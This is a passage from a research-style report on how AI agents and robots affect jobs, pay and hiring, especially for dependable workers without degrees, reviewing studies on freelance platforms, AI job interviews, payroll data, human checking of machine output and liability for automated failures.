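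Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, concludes that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, where things are not in fixed positions. It treats driverless cars as a notable exception because they now operate on a large scale and have promising early safety records. On a production line, engineers can arrange for every part to arrive in the same place, but a hotel guest may leave a towel anywhere. The failures that Kelly and colleagues recorded suggest one reason robots struggle. About 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause of error. Those were questions about pictures, not trials of robots, but a robot that relied on similar models to see would have the same trouble in a hotel room.

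People are usually absent one at a time, but machines can fail together. If four workers each turn up 95% of the time and their absences are unrelated, all four will be missing about once in 160,000 shifts. Four agents that run on one computer system all stop whenever it does. Different agents can also make the same mistakes. In one family of easy questions, 15 of the 18 models, from three competing companies, failed on the same variant. Using a second company's agent to check the first one's work would have caught few of those errors.

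Employers of low-paid workers also have to replace those who leave. At the railway project in Dakar, more than half of the untrained workers had left by the final survey, though construction projects shed staff as they wind down. An AI agent doesn't resign, and a firm can copy it with all its instructions, but the company that sells it can withdraw it. In the summer of 2026, Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, then a new model, to help choose their questions. By the time they ran the final tests, Google had retired it and was redirecting requests to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. An employer whose agent is replaced this way has to test the new one from the start.

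## What has happened to workers where AI agents and robots were deployed?

Pay has barely changed in the jobs that AI has entered. In the United States, though, young people's employment in these jobs has fallen behind their employment in other jobs, mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people into them. On a large freelance marketplace, clients have shifted work towards freelancers who charge less. They may also give less weight to ratings of whether a freelancer delivers, although the evidence for this is weaker. There is almost no direct evidence on whether dependable workers still earn more than careless ones in these jobs.

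### Ratings and prices on Upwork

Upwork is an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for short contracts, from data entry to legal translation. When a contract ends, the client can leave a score and a comment that later clients see, and the platform awards badges such as "Top Rated". These records reflect talent and good manners as well as reliability, but few large datasets are better public evidence of which workers finish the job.

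Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they predicted how much work each freelancer would win from four kinds of information: how she describes herself, her education and past jobs, her record with earlier clients, and her hourly rate. They measured how much each kind contributed to the prediction by fitting the model with every combination of the four and averaging the difference each one made.

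In a hypothetical example, the average freelancer wins 10 contracts a year and the model predicts 14 for one translator. Her record with clients contributes +3 to the difference, and her low rate contributes +1. Siddiq and Zhang measured how such contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared fields where a language model could do much of the work, such as translation, with fields where it could do almost none, such as audio production.

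They also checked how easily chance could produce the same results by shuffling the AI exposure scores among 102 job categories 2,000 times. The last two columns of the table give the share of shuffles that produced a change at least as large as the real one.

| Information | Change since ChatGPT | Change in the last year of data | Shuffles as large, whole period | Shuffles as large, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
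| Self-description | −2.8% | −3.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Education and past jobs | −2.4% | −3.2% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Ratings and past feedback | −2.9% | −3.5% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Hourly rate | +1.1% | +1.8% | 6.1% | 5.9% |

Of the three kinds of personal information, ratings and feedback had the largest fall over the whole period, but chance could also most easily explain that fall. Ratings are better measured than the other information because Siddiq and Zhang rebuilt each freelancer's ratings record quarter by quarter, while they had only one snapshot of the rest, from March 2026.

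The fall in the ratings group's contribution may reflect lower demand rather than clients caring less about ratings. The group includes the titles of past contracts and the comments on them, which reveal what kind of work the freelancer does. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed field won about 7% fewer contracts than those in an unexposed one. If clients order fewer translations, a profile full of praise for translations will predict less work than before, even if clients choose among translators as they used to. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four contributions together have to fall by about as much as demand does. They regard the uneven change as the real finding, because price's contribution rose while the other three fell.

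Their second test is less open to this objection. They divided freelancers into those with strong and weak profiles before ChatGPT and tracked the gap in contracts between the two groups. The gap narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed field than in an unexposed one, and by 10.3% more in the last year. Work also moved from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones, by 7.9% in the last year. But a third of the shuffles produced a narrowing as large as the 6.2%, and 17% produced one as large as the 10.3%. The test also combines ratings with education and self-description, so it can't show whether a good record with clients has lost value.

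All of these estimates compare translation, the most exposed field, with an unexposed one. Customer service has about two-thirds of translation's exposure score, and data entry about a quarter. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, as Siddiq and Zhang assume, the fall for ratings would be about 2% in customer service and under 1% in data entry. These are changes in how much work people win. The study doesn't show whether a well-rated freelancer can still charge more.

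### Applications that no longer prove effort

Clients can also judge freelancers by their applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short written proposal and a price. Before language models, a proposal closely tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals took more effort, and applicants who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

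After language models spread, clients' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply. Clients still wanted the job finished, but the proposals no longer predicted who would complete it. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better tailored ones had taken less effort. Spence's theory predicts this failure when a signal becomes as easy for careless people to produce as for careful ones.

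Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Ratings could not replace the lost information, because the characteristics that clients could see, including reputation on the platform, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. "Ability" here includes coding skill as well as diligence. Losing the information in written applications harms cleaners who never wrote cover letters less than programmers who wrote good ones.

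AI can also lower the price of each job directly. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. According to the study, when clients use the same tools as workers, the price comes to be based on the faster time. If so, a freelancer who delivers a translation on time, for example, would be paid for the two hours it now takes instead of eight. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, and a lower price for everybody would not by itself change the premium for keeping promises.

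### Persistence, schooling and experience

In the wider American labour market, Makridis and Hickman found that the rising premium in occupations requiring persistence, initiative and similar traits remained after they accounted for how much reasoning ability each occupation requires. They also found that the premium had fallen in occupations requiring cooperation, concern for others, emotional control and tolerance of stress, which receptionists and care assistants need every day.

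Both premiums are measured for occupations rather than individuals, so neither can show whether employers now pay more for someone who sticks at a dull task. The first premium's rise was concentrated in occupations exposed to language models, which is some evidence against the idea that AI has already made jobs requiring persistence worth less.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses American pay data from 2018 to June 2026 to study the returns to schooling and experience, which employers can see on a CV. It compares the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed. After ChatGPT's release, the return to a year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, from a starting point of 7.5. An extra year of experience became worth 0.26 log points more for people three years out of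 education, about the same as before for people fifteen years out, and 0.12 log points less for people twenty-five years out.

In exposed American office jobs, four more years of schooling used to raise pay by about 30 log points and now raise it by about two fewer, which slightly narrows the lead of workers with a degree over those without one. The change may also reduce what conscientious people earn, because the Finnish premium for conscientiousness came almost entirely through education. If the return to schooling fell by about 7% in Finland, as it did in these American jobs, that premium would drop from 5.4 log points to about 5.0. This is a rough calculation, since it applies a result for some American occupations to all Finnish men.

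Levy Yeyati and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of knowledge AI supplies. Schools teach knowledge that can be written down, which AI now provides cheaply, while people learn judgment by practice. Experience late in a career loses value because some of it consists of routines that the new technology replaces. Another possible reason for the gain early in a career is that three years of steady work are evidence of dependability. An employer who trusts diplomas and polished applications less might pay more for that evidence. The data don't measure dependability, so they can't separate these explanations.

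### Customer service and job interviews

In an experiment by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, generative AI raised the productivity of customer service agents by 14%, and less experienced agents gained the most (cited in Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025, *Beliefs about Bots*).

Suppose an experienced agent resolves 10 queries an hour and a beginner 8. If the software raises them to 10.5 and 9.6, the experienced agent's lead drops from 25% to 9%, and an employer that pays by output would have less reason to pay her more. Reliability is different from experience, though, and software that suggests replies doesn't help an agent who logs in an hour late. It might help a careless agent who forgets to mention the refund deadline, and that part of the premium for reliability could shrink.

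AI has also taken over part of the hiring for these jobs. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The applicants wanted call-centre work in the Philippines, according to Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

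Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer than people interviewed by a human, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it 30 days later. Since the last two increases are nearly equal, the people who started seem to have been no more likely to stay. Chicago Booth also reports that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but this doesn't fit the 18% and 17% figures, because the number still at work would have to rise by 25%.

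Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in productivity among workers hired through AI interviews, and firms dismissed similar shares of these workers and those hired through human interviews. The most likely explanation is that human interviewers had missed suitable applicants. The AI interviews were more structured and more consistent across applicants, while still adapting to each person's answers, and recruiters learned more from them.

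The machine's consistency was valuable here because the company's many recruiters each did the task a little differently. Jabarian and Henkel argue that this kind of automation has its main advantage in such settings. Few recruiters used to ask every applicant the same careful questions, and a machine now does so every time. The experiment did not measure what happened to the recruiters' pay or jobs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job, and that some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical trouble.

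### Stockrooms, care work and other physical jobs

Physical jobs have changed less, at least in American payroll data. In the July 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly employment data, trends for stock clerks differed little by age, and employment grew more among home health aides aged 22 to 25 than among older aides. Both occupations have low exposure to AI on most measures.

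Those measures mainly rate what language models can do, so a robot that carries shelves to a stock clerk hardly affects the score. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) describes an index by Tomei and Teeselink that rates how well reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error, could automate each task. It gives high scores to jobs that involve monitoring and control, such as gas plant operator and railway conductor, which the language-model measures overlook. People in these jobs spend long hours watching for something that rarely happens, so employers depend heavily on their reliability. The index does not measure whether any operator has lost work.

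Lee and colleagues measured which tasks people have handed to AI agents. They collected about 888,000 files of instructions that users had written for their agents and shared on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and compared the text with descriptions of nearly 18,000 work tasks. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, the match was closer in better-paid occupations. This suggests that agents have so far reached better-paid clerical and technical jobs more than the lowest-paid work. However, the people who share such files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, and a hotel that used an agent to plan its cleaning rota would be unlikely to publish the instructions.

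These figures don't separate employers that installed warehouse robots, automated ordering or driverless vehicles from those that did not, so they can't show whether a dependable warehouse picker, counter assistant or driver is better or worse off than before.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The largest body of evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed its payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. Across all ages, employment in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% after November 2022, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

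Between 2022 and 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

Firms reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Rates of leaving and dismissal also fell in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to carry out tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the procedural, easily checked tasks for which firms used to hire beginners. Beginners are useful in such tasks chiefly because they follow the procedure and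 finish the work. The payroll data don't measure workers' habits, so this link with reliability is an inference.

Fewer first jobs could increase or reduce the effect of reliability on a person's chance of being employed, depending on how firms choose among applicants. As an invented example, suppose a call centre gets 200 applications a year, half of them from dependable people.

| | Dependable people hired, of 100 | Less dependable people hired, of 100 | Total hired |
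|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Stricter about dependability | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Same standards, fewer places | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| No longer checks dependability | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Payroll records would show the same 20% fall in the last three rows. In the second row, dependable people lose nothing and their advantage doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points, while in the last row it disappears. The Upwork results would fit the last row if clients do give less weight to ratings. Over time, there could also be a growing number of young people who can't prove they are reliable, because they never got a first job that would earn them references.

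Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment grew overall but fell in the jobs most exposed to AI, and the gap between exposed and other jobs extended to workers up to age 30. The exposed jobs that people have to do on site include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, and many employers hire people without degrees for these jobs.

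Pay has changed much less than employment. Young people's real starting pay in exposed jobs stayed about the same relative to other jobs. Among people of all ages who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. The data exclude overtime, bonuses and tips. Employers may also be slow to change wages, so pay could still fall.

It is uncertain how much of the employment gap AI caused. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 they had only returned to their earlier position, and the decline continued for more than three years afterward. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points. It halved to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how many graduates each occupation employs. This may be because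 something other than AI hurt young graduates, or because AI is best at the knowledge that graduates have, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method. The payroll sample also has too few shops, hotels and restaurants, which employ many of the workers this question is about.

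### Small effects in Denmark

Danish data allow a more direct test because they record which workplaces use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including customer support specialists and office clerks, two occupations that are closer to low-credential work than most of the others.

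Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after the technology arrived, and found no effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations they studied, including customer support, or among people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

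In Denmark, as in the United States, employment fell among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut jobs or hire fewer young people than other workplaces. If AI were directly reducing entry-level hiring, the decline should have been larger at firms that had adopted it.

This weakens the case that AI caused the fall but doesn't rule it out. The Danish data cover chatbots and end in December 2024, before AI agents that complete whole tasks became much more capable. The American gap kept widening until the data ended in June 2026. Comparing firms misses any jobs lost because adopters take customers from other firms. Firms might also stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt AI soon.

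Danish chatbot users were more likely than others to move into a different occupation, especially IT support and clerical work, which don't require formal credentials. Those who moved had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed workers, though they were too few to affect the average. This suggests that AI can help with the knowledge a new job requires, which is encouraging for dependable workers without a diploma. The survey can't show whether dependable people were the ones who moved, or whether ambitious people took up chatbots and would have changed jobs anyway.

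### What employers say they plan

Employers' plans may show what will happen to workers before payroll data do. Brüll and colleagues surveyed tax advisers in Germany between November 2024 and April 2025. They asked how much of the work in four occupations could be automated, then showed a randomly chosen majority of them an official estimate. It put the share of core tasks that could be automated at 100% for tax clerks, whose job does not require a degree, and 62% for tax advisers. Most employers had guessed lower.

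Learning the official figure did not change how many people employers planned to hire or dismiss in the short run, and job advertisements showed no change either. But employers expected higher revenue and profits. Because an official schedule largely fixes tax advisers' fees, the extra money would have to come from clerks serving more clients. Employers planned almost no extra pay growth, even though tax clerks had been hard to find for years. They expected to spend more on training and to need staff for new tasks, such as checking compliance and working with AI tools.

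The tax offices therefore planned to retain the clerks and keep most of the gain for themselves. Similarly, soft-skills training in the garment factories raised productivity but not wages. Firms that were already regular users of AI planned fewer dismissals but also fewer new hires, which matches the American pattern of firms hiring fewer beginners while existing workers keep their jobs. The survey did not cover what kind of person the firms would look for when hiring.

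UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* reports that Amazon, Salesforce, Allianz and HP have all cited AI as a reason for recent job cuts, and that JPMorgan Chase said AI had allowed it to reduce staffing in some departments by 30% to 40%. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and these announcements don't show which workers lost their jobs.

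Euronews' *Human skills increasingly in demand as AI reshapes labour market, PwC finds* (2026) reports that employers value judgment, creativity and leadership more as AI takes on routine tasks. PwC, the consultancy that made this claim, also sells employers advice on the subject. Dependability is not on that list, but employers may want it as much as ever and take it for granted.

### Pay, jobs and hiring criteria compared

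The main studies measured different outcomes, so findings that appear to conflict can all be correct.

| Study | Level of pay | Chance of work | What employers or clients look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiq and Zhang, Upwork | Not measured | Down 7% in the most exposed field | Lower prices; ratings perhaps count for less |
| Galdin and Silbert, Freelancer.com | Down 5% in a simulation | Down for the most able, up for the least able in a simulation | Tailored proposals count for much less |
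| Jabarian and Henkel, call centres | Not measured | Offers up 12% after AI interviews | Recruiters still decide, with better information |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US payrolls | Little change in base pay | 19% shortfall at ages 22 to 25 | Not measured |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | No effect above 2% | No effect at workplaces that encouraged chatbots | Not measured |

The table has no column for the reliability premium because none of these studies recorded both how dependable each worker was and what they earned. Average pay can't substitute for it, because careful clerks could gain what careless ones lose without changing the average. Upwork's ratings come closest to measuring dependability, but the outcome measured there is the number of contracts rather than pay. Evidence on attendance and punctuality is missing.

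Existing sources could fill part of this gap. The Finnish study that links army personality tests to tax records stops in 2015, and extending it past 2022 would show whether the pay return to dutifulness has changed in jobs exposed to AI. The OECD asked adults about their conscientiousness and pay in 2023, when few firms had reorganised work around AI, so repeating the survey would allow a comparison. Both studies would also need to include people without jobs, because pay data miss anyone firms have stopped hiring.

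## Does work alongside machines create new demand for dependable people?

Machines create some work for dependable people. Somebody has to check what they produce, handle the cases they can't, free them when they get stuck and answer for the result. A careful person in such a job can protect far more output than before. But one person can often look after many machines, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The best-paid checking also tends to require expertise that most low-credential workers lack.

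### What a careful checker is worth

The O-ring model of automation implies that the work left to people gains value when machine output depends on it. Checking is a clear case. Suppose a hotel chain's AI agent pays refunds and a person reviews them. The difference in value between two reviewers is

refunds × agent's error rate × cost of an error × difference in the share of errors caught

In this invented example, a mistake costs €10, a careful reviewer catches 90% of mistakes and a careless one catches 50%.

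| Refunds a day | Agent's mistakes | Careful reviewer saves | Careless reviewer saves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | €90 | €50 | €40 |
| 1,000 | 20 | €180 | €100 | €80 |
| 1,000 | 2 | €18 | €10 | €8 |
| 10,000 | 20 | €180 | €100 | €80 |

Care is worth more when there are more refunds and less when the agent is better. With a minimum wage of €75 a day, the chain would hire only the careful reviewer in the first row, either reviewer in the second and fourth, and neither in the third. In the last row, the reviewer would have to look at a refund every three seconds for eight hours, so in practice she would check a sample or rely on software to pick out the doubtful ones.

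Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory around this limit on human attention. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which are much harder to expand. They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code spread first, since a person can judge their output in seconds. Their theory sorts tasks by these two costs (the hotel examples are this report's).

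| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Paying a standard refund | Renegotiating hundreds of supplier contracts |
| Hard to automate | Cleaning a room | Calming a distressed guest |

The top right-hand cell worries them most, because firms can produce a lot of work there that nobody has properly checked. They predict that pay will fall towards the cost of computing for any task that is easy to measure, however prestigious. They expect pay to rise for people who can verify important work and are willing to take responsibility for it, even if others have more formal education.

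Demand for checkers may not help a dependable worker without a degree, because attendance and obedience to a checklist are among the easiest things to measure. The checkers Catalini and colleagues describe are experienced people who can recognise a wrong answer that looks right. They gained that experience by doing routine work, which firms are now giving to machines. If firms hire fewer beginners, as American payroll data suggest, dependable beginners will lose the usual way to become checkers. Existing checkers will become scarcer and probably better paid.

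The need for checking also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms can profit from releasing unchecked work when other people bear the losses. The refund formula counts only what an error costs the hotel. If the agent underpays guests who never complain, the careful reviewer's advantage disappears, although her work matters as much to the guests.

### People still steer the machines that write software

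The best current evidence that automated work still requires people comes from the companies that build AI. Google's safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that some parts of AI research are being automated "but humans remain involved". Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

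Der Spiegel (2026) reports that developers at Anthropic use AI to write more than 80% of the code for AI systems but have to check it line by line. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes people setting research priorities, judging results and deciding whether to release a system. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) identifies review as the next bottleneck as AI speeds up coding.

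The same companies can also spread their people thinly across agents' work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

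All these people are highly paid specialists. Their employers need them to know which experiment is worth running or why a program is wrong, and would not hire someone who couldn't read the code, however punctual. The figures are therefore better evidence that machines need human judgment than that they need human dependability.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much human involvement their computer-based tasks should have. In 45.2% of the occupations, the most common answer was an equal partnership between person and machine, though workers' wishes don't determine what employers buy. The study also ranked skills by the wages they now go with and by how much human involvement their tasks need. Analysing information ranked lower on the second measure than on the first, while interpersonal and organisational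 skills ranked higher. Being organised is part of conscientiousness, so this is mildly encouraging for dependable people.

Workforce experts tend to name qualities other than dependability. In ABC News' *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026), Maria Flynn, who runs the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, listed relationship building, conflict resolution, motivating others and ethical judgment as the skills most resistant to AI.

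### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Even a dependable person finds it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen before they began to miss signals. Norman Mackworth tested this with a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped twice as far. His volunteers had to press a key when they saw a double jump. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. They did no better for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

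Mackworth's volunteers had no machine to help them. Automation bias adds to the problem when a machine does the work and a person only supervises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. A person can do this by accepting wrong advice or missing a fault that the machine didn't report.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the same weakness in 36 people who worked with an AI coding agent. Each person received some correct programs, some with an error that made a test fail visibly, and some with a hidden error that the tests missed. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden errors and remained highly confident that the work was right. Many checked the program, but with general tests that could not have exposed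 the hidden error, and some found evidence of the error but misread it.

Interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 other AI users before the experiment give mixed evidence on whether a more conscientious person would have done better. One user knew they weren't checking properly and called it "more of a discipline problem", which a conscientious person should have less of. Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly", and good intentions do little to prevent a lapse that a person doesn't notice. A third stopped checking after seeing that the AI was doing a good job, so people have less reason to stay alert as machines become more consistent.

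Effort matters in some settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Someone who makes the corrections anyway would be worth more to an employer, and low-credential workers do this kind of checking.

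Laboratory studies may also understate how reliable people are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answers. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. A military experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and fewer than 10% of answers in either group showed automation bias. But that experiment counted only cases where people followed bad advice, and a person watching a warehouse robot is more likely to err by missing a fault that nothing has flagged.

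These limits change the refund example. Suppose 20 mistakes scattered among 10,000 correct refunds are so hard to find that the careful reviewer catches 30% of them and the careless one 20%. The reviewers would then save the hotel €60 and €40 a day, so at a minimum wage of €75 a day it would hire neither. The difference in what they save would also shrink from €80 to €20 a day.

The wage theory of Shapiro and Stiglitz, discussed earlier, implies the opposite. A supervisor can't tell whether someone is watching a machine until it fails. If it fails once in four years, the detection rate is 0.25 a year. In the earlier hotel example, that raises the lowest wage that stops an ordinary worker slacking from €10.50 an hour to €18. A worker who dislikes slacking would need only €12, so people who can be trusted unwatched are especially valuable for this kind of work.

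Employers can get around this by simulating failures. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, so that supervisors can see within days which screeners are paying attention. Frequent test images also help keep screeners alert by giving them something to find. Like other monitoring, these tests weaken the case for paying extra for trust, unless screeners can show their scores to other employers.

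### Jobs looking after machines

Remote assistance for driverless cars is the clearest new job of this kind. When a car can't interpret something, such as a closed lane, it sends a request to a person, who advises it but doesn't steer. In February 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told the US senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 such assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service, told CNBC in 2023 that it had one for every 15 to 20.

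About half of Waymo's assistants worked in the Philippines. A taxi driver has to be in the same city as the passenger, but an assistant needs only a fast connection, a driving licence and training. A dependable American driver who applied for the work would compete with dependable people in countries where wages are much lower. Driverless fleets also need cleaners and mechanics on site, and those jobs can't move abroad.

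Warehouse robots need people to work alongside them. *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs With Robots* (New York Times, 2025) describes one of Amazon's most automated warehouses, in Shreveport, Louisiana, where more than 160 people worked as robotics technicians. They earned at least $24.45 an hour, while ordinary warehouse pay started at $19.50. The 25% difference rewards technical training as well as steady habits. According to the same article, Amazon employed about a quarter fewer people at the warehouse than it would have needed without automation. A reliable picker who qualifies as a technician gains from the robots, but there are too few technician jobs for most pickers.

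In customer service, people take over the conversations that AI can't resolve. The Swedish payments company Klarna, which had said its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, began recruiting people again in 2025 so that customers could always reach a human. Bloomberg reported that it planned to use remote workers with flexible hours, including students. Such jobs are open to people without degrees, but AI now handles the easy queries. The remaining workers deal with angry or confused customers all day, so they need patience and tact more than accuracy in routine work.

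Data annotators label training examples for AI systems and judge the systems' answers. Some of this work requires little more than care and literacy, and it can pay very badly. Time reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI through a contractor took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. As models improve, companies want annotators who can spot mistakes that an ordinary careful reader would miss. In September 2025, according to Business Insider, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 generalist annotators and said it would greatly expand its team of specialists in fields such as science and finance.

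These cases cover few employers, and none shows what a dependable attendant earns compared with a careless one. In three of the four, though, the employer can choose from a very large pool of applicants, which usually keeps pay low even when the work requires care.

### When machines do the checking

Unlike Mackworth's subjects, machines can watch a dial for a year as closely as they did in the first minute. AI agents are already better at some kinds of monitoring than at harder work. The agents that Udinmwen describes passed 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks of another kind. If that pattern is general, employers will automate monitoring first and keep people for difficult repairs.

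Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to check AI, because the two systems may share blind spots. The earlier finding that 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant of an easy question supports this warning. People are useful as checkers because they make different mistakes from machines, and checking doesn't always require a degree. For instance, human test-takers did better with images than with rules, so a hotel might ask a cleaner to check whether a photographed room is ready.

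But that kind of check needs a person only while machine vision is poor. Catalini and colleagues also expect better tools to condense a machine's long record of actions into a short signal that an expert can check quickly. Each expert could then supervise more machines, and fewer people would be needed to read the records in full.

### Someone to hold responsible

Laws and contracts require a human for some work, even if a machine is better at it. In most American states a machine may count a patient's pills, but a licensed pharmacist has to approve the prescription. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many important decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU's AI Act will require firms that use systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

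These rules protect jobs, but mostly for people with qualifications. A pharmacist needs a degree and a licence. An employer complying with the AI Act would find it easier to defend a supervisor with a certificate than one whose only credential is ten years of never missing a shift.

Catalini and colleagues expect people who accept liability for machines' work to earn more. This assumes they can bear the loss. A reviewer who earns €2,000 a month can't compensate anyone for a €1 million mistake, so the money has to come from her employer or its insurer. She can still lose her job, her reputation or, in the worst case, her liberty.

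In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure even when that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of an Air France airliner.

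A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can affect an hourly worker. A self-driving test car that Uber was developing killed a woman who was crossing the road. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber for supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

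She could have braked if she had been watching, so the case is less one-sided than some of Elish's. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and a more dependable operator would have reduced the risk without eliminating it. The refund reviewer with three seconds for each decision is in a worse position, because she could not do the job she signs for however careful she was.
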